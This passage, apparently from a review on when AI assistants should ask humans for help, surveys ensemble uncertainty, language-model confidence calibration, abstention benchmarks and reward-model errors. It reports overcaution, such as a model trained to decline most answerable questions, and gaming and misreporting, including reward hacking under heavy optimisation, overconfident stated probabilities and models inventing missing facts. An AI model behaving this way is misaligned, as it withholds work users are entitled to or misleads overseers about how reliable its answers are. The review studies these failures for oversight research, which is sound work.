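epistemic variance = k / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

where τ² is the prior variance of each weight and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ten times as many weights means ten times the variance, while more data reduces it.

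Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested whether neural networks behave this way. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with dropout, on different amounts of data and with layers of different widths. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little training data, where in theory it should be highest. The larger networks were also more accurate, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

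Fellaji and Pennerath then used the epistemic estimate to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers. This worked well for large networks trained on plenty of data. For large networks trained on little data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the networks tended to disagree less about the unfamiliar pictures than about the familiar ones. A system that used this disagreement to decide what to ask about would tend to choose familiar pictures over unfamiliar ones. The AUROC also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on a lot of data, and the researchers could not explain why.

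In another experiment, with ensembles of more common image networks, uncertainty rose with the amount of training data up to about 1,000 pictures, then began to fall. With very small training sets, the networks were about as uncertain about pictures they got right as about those they got wrong.

In the larger study, Fellaji and colleagues counted how often epistemic uncertainty fell when they moved to a smaller network, as theory says it should. For ordinary ensembles, it fell in none of the comparisons on MNIST and in 15% of those on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the estimate rather than the theory. Mutual information calculated from the exact probabilities of all possible weights must fall on average as data accumulate. Because it sometimes rose in their experiments, they conclude that the ensembles approximated those probabilities badly.

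### Kirsch's explanation

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers a possible reason for the shrinkage. His argument begins with a developer who trains several ensembles of M networks each. If one network's probability for a label varies between training runs with standard deviation s, an ensemble's average varies with standard deviation

s / √M

With s = 0.2, the disagreement between ensembles is 0.1 for ensembles of four networks and 0.02 for ensembles of 100. It tends to zero as the number of networks per ensemble, M, grows, because all the ensembles approach the same average prediction, which may be wrong.

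The individual networks disagree as much as before. Kirsch shows where the disagreement went with the chain rule for mutual information:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between ensembles + average disagreement within ensembles

As M grows, the left side approaches a constant while the disagreement between ensembles goes to zero. All the disagreement is then within the ensembles, and an observer who sees only their averages can't detect it.

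Kirsch proves this, then hypothesizes that a single wide network behaves like an ensemble, because a wide layer adds up the contributions of many internal units much as an ensemble averages its members. If so, several wide networks behave like an ensemble of ensembles, and they will agree more as they get wider, even if they have learned nothing more about the input.

He links this to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, though he calls the connection speculative. The theory gives less support than he suggests, because in its standard version, networks that start from different random functions keep some of that difference on inputs away from the training data. Young's linear model also kept a disagreement that depended on the starting weights.

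### Kirsch's experiments

To illustrate the part he proved, Kirsch took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in different ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. The grouping doesn't change the average of all 24 predictions. But on photographs of house numbers, larger groups disagreed less with each other, and their disagreement became somewhat less useful for detecting that the photographs were unfamiliar. On a toy problem, he found the same shrinking disagreement with random forests, which are collections of decision trees rather than neural networks.

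He then tested the hypothesis about width with ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits. The table shows how much the networks in each ensemble disagreed, measured by mutual information, on new digits and on pictures of clothing. The AUROC measures how well that disagreement distinguishes clothing from digits.

| Width of the networks | Accuracy on digits | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC |
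|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The networks could answer only with a digit, so every answer about clothing was wrong at every width. Disagreement about clothing still fell by half as width increased. Disagreement about digits fell by three quarters, although the error rate on digits fell only from 2% to 1.5%.

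The AUROC improved slightly because disagreement fell faster on digits than on clothing. Widening the networks therefore did not harm the ranking, but a threshold set for narrow networks would not suit wide ones. A machine that asked for help whenever disagreement exceeded 0.15 would ask about the average clothing picture if it used the narrowest networks, but not if it used the widest. Someone could lower the threshold for the wide networks, but would need examples of unfamiliar pictures to know by how much.

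### Recovering the disagreement

If the disagreement is hidden inside large networks, it might be recoverable. Kirsch took one wide network trained on digits and searched within it for ten smaller networks that used different parts of it and were each accurate on the training digits. The ten disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width, but they were worse at detecting clothing than the original network's output probabilities. The search also rewarded differences between the smaller networks, so finding differences is not strong evidence that the wide network had been averaging them. Kirsch agrees that these results don't prove his hypothesis.

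He tried a simpler method on large image models that average their evidence over different parts of a picture before answering. He removed the averaging and treated each part as a member of an ensemble. Disagreement between the parts identified wrong answers better than the original model's uncertainty did for some models, but worse for others. He calls the results mixed but promising.

Fellaji and colleagues instead changed how an ensemble trains. They biased each member slightly toward a different label, as if one invented example of that label accompanied every 20 real ones. With little data, these biases make the members disagree, and with more data the real examples outweigh the biases. Epistemic uncertainty then rose with network size in at least 96% of comparisons, and accuracy stayed about the same. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar pictures rose from 0.69 to 0.74.

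For a machine that must decide when to ask, however, it matters more how well uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. On this measure, the new ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on two datasets and clearly worse on the third, house numbers, where the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.78. The method increased uncertainty and gave it the expected relation to network size, but didn't concentrate it more on the wrong answers.

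### Good calibration with little disagreement

Minderer and colleagues' results are compatible with Kirsch's, because calibration depends on an ensemble's average prediction, while epistemic uncertainty depends on how much its members' predictions differ. Suppose two narrow networks give an email probabilities of 95% and 45% for "delete", while two wider networks both give 70%. Each pair averages 70%, so if owners want 70% of such emails deleted, both pairs are perfectly calibrated on them, but only the narrow pair has any epistemic uncertainty. Averaging can improve calibration while reducing the spread, because it cancels some of the individual networks' errors.

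If the owner knows the answer, the value of asking depends on the average prediction. Suppose a correct deletion is worth 1 and a mistaken one −3. Deleting the email is then worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, leaving it alone is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.7. Both pairs of networks should therefore ask, and both gain the same amount. The argument for deference holds only if the machine's total uncertainty about the person's verdict is right, but the machine doesn't have to correctly classify that uncertainty as epistemic.

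The shrinkage in epistemic uncertainty still causes trouble for two kinds of machine. The first asks its owner only when its epistemic uncertainty is high, because its designers wanted to avoid questions that the owner can't answer either. As its networks get wider, it will ask less often even if it makes mistakes just as often.

The other kind predicts a single number, such as how much the owner would like an action, and doesn't estimate noise, so its only measure of uncertainty is the disagreement within its ensemble. In the earlier off-switch example, with a best guess of 1 and a spread of 1, asking was worth 0.083. If wider networks halved the variance without improving the guess, the value of asking would fall to 0.025. That is less than the penalty of 0.05 per question, so the machine would stop asking.

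Network size also affected total uncertainty in Kirsch's digit experiment. The entropy of the averaged prediction was higher for clothing than for digits, but the difference fell from 0.48 to 0.28 as the networks widened. Minderer and colleagues' findings are reassuring about unusual pictures of familiar things, but less so about things a model has no label for.

### From pictures to preferences

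Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary photographs, and its lessons may not transfer even to other kinds of image. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained to find tumours in conventional stained slides of prostate tissue with networks trained on infrared images of the same tissue. The infrared images contained more information, but the networks trained on them were 76% accurate on new patients, compared with 84% for those trained on stained slides. The infrared networks relied almost entirely on overall colour and ignored the structure of the tissue. Methods for making networks more robust, which researchers had mostly developed on ordinary photographs, didn't solve the problem. If every member of an ensemble relied on colour in the same way, they would agree even about the tumours they missed.

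Calibration is harder to check for human preferences than for image labels. Ovadia and colleagues could calculate how overconfident a network was because they knew what each blurred photograph showed. For preferences, researchers usually have only people's stated choices for comparison, so a model that has learned its raters' oversights will look well calibrated.

Corruption also changes a picture without changing the right answer, whereas a person's preferences can change while the input stays the same. After the owner changes jobs, for example, she may want to keep a trade newsletter that she used to delete. The email looks familiar, so nothing about it would cause an ensemble or a detector of unfamiliar inputs to flag it.

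Finally, the networks in these experiments had no influence over which pictures they were given. An assistant that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. Its average error can therefore be much larger on the actions it chooses than on a random sample, even if its uncertainty is well calibrated on that sample.

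## Tests of language models' confidence in their own answers

An assistant built on a language model could ask for help at the right times only if some signal from the model indicated how likely it was to be wrong. Researchers measure the model's confidence in three main ways, which can give different numbers for the same answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in option B. This works less well for free-form answers, because the probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer. A model might give 40% to "Washington" and 35% to "George Washington", when its total confidence in that man is 75%.

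A developer can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If 14 of 20 replies name Washington, the confidence is 70%. This takes 20 times the computation and, like agreement within an ensemble, doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The simplest method is to ask the model to state a percentage with its answer. This takes one reply and no access to the model's internal probabilities, so it works with any commercial model. But the stated percentage may not match other measures of the model's confidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe models that can correctly state that a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, but don't produce heads 70% of the time when they simulate the flips.

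### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly and, more recently, reason at length before answering.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

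The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The training target for each trivia question was the fraction of the model's 30 answers that were correct. The largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on story completion, which was not part of this training. When the researchers added story completion and two other tasks to the training, the AUROC on story completion rose to 0.853. The model could learn to predict which questions it would answer correctly, but much of that skill was specific to the task.

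According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 found that post-training on instructions and human feedback made token probabilities less well calibrated, even when it improved accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same effect in one of their own models, but using a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three different tests. They warned that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

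Later work attributes the loss of calibration to the training objective. A base model minimises the same logarithmic penalty as an image network, and that penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. Training on human preferences instead rewards the model for favouring the answer people liked, however likely that answer is to be correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a model with 7 billion weights. The base version and a version trained on example answers were better calibrated about the meaning of their answers than a version also trained on preferences, which was badly miscalibrated.

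The damage to calibration is often reversible. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), a preference-trained model had an ECE of 0.195. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.113, and further training that took calibration into account lowered it to 0.024. Training on calibration error alone brought the ECE almost to zero but reduced accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that models whose confidence estimates had become less reliable under reinforcement learning (RL, training by trial and reward) recovered after further training on their own correct answers. Their average ECE was then 0.034 and their AUROC 0.879.

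For models that reason before answering, the reliability of a confidence estimate also depends on when it is taken. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that RL left a model poorly calibrated before it started reasoning, but produced the most useful confidence in completed reasoning of the three training methods compared. A developer who wants an assistant trained this way to ask before it starts a long task would be relying on the poorly calibrated early estimate.

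Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. This distortion is directly relevant to an assistant that reviews its own plans.

### Fifteen models and one human

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. The questions came in four equal groups. Some required picturing moving objects and some required exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

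With four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets an average Brier score of

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875

One human volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows results for the volunteer and eight of the models.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
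| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guesser because they were so confident when they were wrong, although all of them were right more than half the time. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, though GPT-5 Mini and the even smaller GPT-5 Nano both beat GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among Google's most recent models in the test, scored worst of all.

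The best models nearly tied with the volunteer on Brier score partly by answering more questions correctly, while the volunteer was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as appropriate confidence. A model with accuracy a that gave a as its confidence every time would score a(1 − a). For Gemini 3.1 Pro that is 0.143, so varying its confidence from question to question improved its score by about 28%. The improvement was about 44% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about half for the volunteer. (The volunteer's scores on the four groups average 66% rather than 70.5%, but the improvement is about half with either figure.)

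One volunteer can't represent people in general, and the design made some of the distinctions easy. Most models did well at the arithmetic and usually stated 25% on the unknowable questions, the confidence appropriate to a guess. They were right far more often than that, possibly because the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also note that a stated percentage may partly reflect how a model follows the prompt rather than how uncertain it is.

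Still, this is evidence that some commercial models can state useful probabilities about short questions with listed answers. The same model can do much worse on another task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on a simple chart-reading quiz. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% confidence on average but was right 84.3% of the time.

### One hundred open conjectures

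The result was much worse on a far harder test. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model then estimated its chance of settling each one and tried to prove or disprove it. The researchers removed eight conjectures that had already been solved and five that were not stated clearly or faithfully, which left 87.

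The model settled nine of the 87 open problems (10.3%), with proofs that passed a computer check, but its average stated chance of success was 61.7%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would have scored. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

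| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap. The attempts ran for nearly three weeks, with several copies of the model working in parallel and using the internet. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible simplification of a problem for a full proof. On the problem it rated at 90%, for example, it reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

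The way the model chose its problems makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose it considers 1,000 conjectures and really has a 10% chance of solving each. It estimates 5% for 900 of them and 55% for the other 100. Its average estimate is 10%, which is exactly right. But if it lists only the conjectures it rates at 50% or more, the list contains the 100 overestimates, and it will solve about ten of them after predicting 55. This resembles the actual result, so the study can't tell us how overconfident the model would be about conjectures that somebody else had picked. (The same effect inflates the predicted value of any action a machine picks because it has the highest rating.)

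Selection does not fully explain the model's overconfidence. If its probabilities had been strictly calibrated, so that it solved 60% of the problems it rated at 60%, choosing the highly rated problems would not have made it look overconfident. The selected cases are also the important ones for deciding when to ask, since an assistant would go ahead without asking when its confidence was high.

Selection also affects the AUROC, but probably lowers it, because a list that included hopeless conjectures would have given the model easy pairs to rank correctly. The figure of 0.714 is quite uncertain too, because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems.

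### Training models to state honest confidence

Ordinary RL for reasoning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess costs nothing under this rule, and neither does false confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward:

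reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p. It is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some penalties that encourage honesty would not do this. If the penalty used the logarithm of the probability instead of the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward by giving the wrong answer.

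Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. On new questions of this kind, the model had an ECE of 0.37 after ordinary RL and 0.03 after RLCR, and its accuracy was almost the same. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

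In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence twice, before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, a model can only estimate how often it would solve the problem, so its target is the fraction of several attempts that succeed. After reasoning, the target is whether its answer is right. If three of eight attempts succeed, the early target is 37.5% for all eight, while the late target is 100% for the three correct attempts and 0% for the other five. When the researchers swapped the two targets, the late confidence was worse calibrated on all three unfamiliar tests for both models they trained.

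Another obstacle is that a model can't learn to use confidence values it never tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three models before RL and found that each stated less than 50% in under one in 20 replies, even though many answers were wrong. RL adjusts the score behind each confidence value in proportion to

π × (u − J)

where π is how often the model already states that value, u is the average reward for stating it, and J is the model's average reward overall. If 30% would be the honest answer but the model states it once in 1,000 replies, the push towards it is only a thousandth of the reward it would gain.

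The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before RL. The model answers each question 50 times. Each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Training uses equal numbers of answers for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

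The table shows results on tasks unlike those used in training. The CALIBER rows are for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. GPQA contains difficult science questions, TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, and SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts.

| Method and test | ECE after ordinary RL | ECE after honesty training | AUROC after honesty training |
|---|---|---|---|
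| RLCR, average of six tests | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| CALIBER, GPQA | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| CALIBER, TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| CALIBER, SimpleQA | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| CalibSFT then RLCR, average of eight tests | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

These large improvements came with little or no loss of accuracy, and they show that ordinary RL, rather than a fixed limit of language models, causes much of the overconfidence. But calibration was worst where the model knew least. On SimpleQA, it answered about 5% of questions correctly, so its ECE of 0.40 corresponds to an average stated confidence of around 45%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often still high on unfamiliar tasks, and that their models sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

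CalibSFT without RL shows that calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. On unfamiliar tasks, it lowered the base model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less overconfident on average but slightly worse at distinguishing its wrong answers from its correct ones.

### Declining to answer

All these tests require the model to give its confidence as a number. Users don't normally ask for one, so they depend on the model to say when it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do this, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and provides the prescription in milligrams per kilogram, but not the dog's weight. Other questions rest on false premises or have no known answer.

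The 20 models were from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and o1. Larger models were almost no better than smaller ones at declining questions they shouldn't answer. Two models declined such questions 24% less often on average after they were trained to reason, even in mathematics and science, and they often invented the missing information. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no more likely to decline the others, and on one dataset it declined less often. A prompt describing when not to answer helped models decline correctly, whether or not they were trained to reason.

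The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the models learned to give definite answers because they were rewarded for correct ones.

Later studies mostly support the finding about reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found that the reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they declined to answer. They tended to detect early that information was missing, but kept reasoning. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models instructions for a robot and a picture of the scene. The models declined 41.3% of the time when an instruction referred to an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have referred to several objects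 and a question would have settled which one was meant. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 decline less often.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* found that size had little effect within the GPT-5.4 family, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to be better at declining to answer.

In a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5 was better calibrated at standard or high reasoning effort than at low. The results above seem to conflict with this, but the two kinds of test measure different things. A model can have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and state it when the prompt demands one, but still answer when that estimate is low.

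*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained a reasoning model on a single unanswerable question. The teacher was a copy of the same model, given a two-sentence instruction to decline when appropriate. After training, the model was nearly ten times less likely to override its own recognition that something was missing. Measurements of its internal state showed that its ability to detect the missing information hadn't changed. Failures on unanswerable questions therefore come partly from not acting on doubt the model already has. Whether assistants that can take actions hold back when in doubt needs separate testing.

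Training can also make a model decline too many questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering. One small model declined 35.7% of unanswerable questions before training and 89.3% afterwards, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Other systems correctly answered 65.7% of the answerable questions it declined, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions, so the ones it declined were barely harder than average. An assistant trained this way would seem cautious, but it would ask for help with many easy questions as well as hard ones.

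### Whether a different threshold is enough

Stated confidence is now fairly reliable on short multiple-choice questions, at least from the best models, and on tasks like those used to train it. It is unreliable on hard open-ended problems and unfamiliar obscure facts, and models often fail to express doubt when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The ranking of answers by confidence usually degrades less than calibration does, so a natural fix is to keep using the model's confidence but require a higher level of it before the system may act alone.

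A model's stated confidence is easy to correct with enough labelled examples. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated the emotion in texts, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.624. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.351, while Platt scaling, which can shift confidence up or down as well as stretch it, reduced it to 0.005 after being fitted to 1,000 labelled examples.

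That near-perfect score is less useful than it looks, because Platt scaling seems to have replaced the model's confidence with a nearly constant number, like the 60% the assistant stated for every email. The figures fit a model that was right about 15% of the time. Stating 15% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.13, and Platt scaling achieved 0.130. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so the best it could do was move every confidence to about 50%, which is 35 points too high.

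The ratings ranked the conjectures more usefully, but changing the threshold would still have limited value. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more, compared with 7.1% of the rest. This difference would help a mathematician decide where to spend computing time, but not a machine that should act alone only when it is more likely right than wrong, because the model solved fewer than half the problems in every band of the table. If the machine acted alone on every problem rated at 80% or more, it would be wrong on six of the nine.

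The threshold must also suit the model and the task. In Sánchez's chart quiz, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, but GPT-5.6's stated confidence averaged 97.9% and Claude Fable 5's averaged 89.3%. If both had to ask the user whenever their confidence fell below 95%, Claude Fable 5 would probably ask far more often, despite being equally accurate. As with the image networks, the developer needs labelled examples from the new task to set the threshold.

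Even with a perfectly placed threshold, a machine can separate its right answers from its wrong ones only as well as its confidence scores rank them. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.7, typical of the honesty-trained models on unfamiliar tasks, a machine that must ask for help with 90% of its wrong answers will also ask for help with roughly 70% of its right ones. With an AUROC of 0.9, that share would fall to roughly 30%.

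## Experiments with learned models of human preferences

Reward models estimate what people want, so their errors are more directly relevant to the argument for deference than a network's mistakes about photographs or a chatbot's mistakes about trivia.

### Learning scores from comparisons

To learn from raters' choices between pairs of answers, a reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

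P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between scores affects a model's predictions, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a request changes nothing. This is harmless in a single model, but two models in an ensemble could make the same predictions and still appear to disagree by 10 points. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which it calls crucial and often overlooked. Without a fixed zero, a machine also can't tell from the score alone whether an action is better than doing nothing, unless raters compared the two.

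A more serious limitation is that the difference in scores measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Suppose 99% of owners would rather have a certain newsletter deleted than kept. The formula gives a difference of log 99, or about 4.6, although the newsletter hardly matters. If 60% of owners would rather an assistant did not sign a certain contract for them, the difference is only about 0.4, although signing could ruin some of them. The value of asking depends on how much harm is possible, which these scores don't measure even when they fit the choices perfectly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* and suggest that developers also collect data on how strongly raters prefer one answer.

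To add uncertainty, a developer calculates a spread u for each score r and treats the range from r − u to r + u, or some multiple of it, as plausible. If the scores of 2 and 1 each have a spread of 0.4, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, and the chance that the rater prefers A is between 55% and 86%. The spread usually comes from an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation, so it has the same weaknesses as those methods.

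### Why choosing the top-rated option makes errors worse

Developers use reward models to choose between answers, either directly or in training. The direct method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers with a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates.

Suppose 100 options have the same true value, and the estimate of each has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one is too high by about 2.5 on average. This excess grows with the number of options.

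| Number of options | Average overrating of the top-rated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and warned that the disappointment it causes can be substantial. The effect can also stop a machine from asking a human. Suppose all 100 options are slightly harmful, each worth −0.5, while doing nothing is worth 0. The top-rated option will have an estimate of about 2. The machine's standard error of 1 is accurate for every option before it chooses one, but if it still uses that error for the top-rated option, it calculates that asking is worth only 0.008. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it acts without asking and loses 0.5, which a human could have prevented.

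Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with a prior for the true values. Suppose the true values of the 100 options also follow a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is now about 3.55 on average. Since true differences and errors contribute equally to the variation, the correct adjustment halves every estimate. This lowers the highest estimate to an average of about 1.77, which is also the average true value of the option the machine picks. In the earlier example, where the options didn't differ, the correct prior would have given them all the same estimate.

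A correct prior removes the inflation completely because each adjusted estimate is already the average true value given everything the machine has observed, and choosing the largest one adds no new information. But the machine must be right about how both the true values and its errors are distributed. If it assumes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is actually 1, it reduces the top estimate only to 2.84, which is still about 1.1 too high. Nobody knows the right prior for the value of everything an assistant might do, and the proofs about misspecified preference learning show what can happen when a machine starts from a wrong one.

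Averaging several reward models also helps if their errors are independent. With five such models, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good options is overrated by 1.1 instead of 2.5. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for shared error implies that the overrating falls only to 2.3. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for language models trained on an average of reward models. As the number of reward models grows, the independent errors disappear, but the language model still optimises any bias the reward models share.

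Reinforcement learning magnifies errors in another way. Developers normally reward a high score and subtract a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the original language model. The best possible result of this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the reward model overrates an answer by N, the odds of that answer against a correctly rated one are too high by a factor of

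e^(N/λ)

An error of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7 when λ is 1, and by about 3,000 when λ is 0.25. Actual training falls short of the theoretical best, so these factors are only a guide, but they explain why a reward model that works well under light optimisation can fail under heavy optimisation. As optimisation increases, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers first improves and then declines. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

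### An early test of disagreement

An ensemble could limit this damage if its members disagreed most where their scores were most wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether members disagree in this way in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer, mostly using summaries of Reddit posts. All the members started from the same pretrained language model but differed in the random starting weights of their last layer and in which comparisons they learned from.

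The averaged predictions were well calibrated. But when people labeled the 4,096 comparisons on which an ensemble's members disagreed most, the ensemble learned no faster than it did from random comparisons. Similar methods had worked in simulated robotics and video games.

This failure could have had other causes, so the researchers measured the quality of the disagreement directly. They replaced the human raters with a model trained on all the human data, so that the correct probability for every comparison was known. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. (A correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the errors perfectly, and 0 that it contained no information about them.) If the relationship followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.36, a machine that asked about the fifth of cases with the most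 disagreement would catch about 37% of the worst fifth of its errors, compared with 20% if it asked at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They saw a conflict between two ways of reducing the need for human labels. Fine-tuning works with little data because the result stays close to the pretrained model, but that closeness also keeps the ensemble's members from disagreeing. Their evidence covers one task and models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters. The test was also lenient in one respect, because the stand-in for the human raters was a language model too, and any mistake it had learned from the human data counted as correct.

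### Penalising disagreement

A year later, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people, and trained ensembles of five much smaller models, mostly with 44 million parameters each, to imitate its choices. In some experiments they reversed a random 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree.

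They compared three ways of combining the five scores. One took the average and another took the lowest score. The third subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = average − λ × variance

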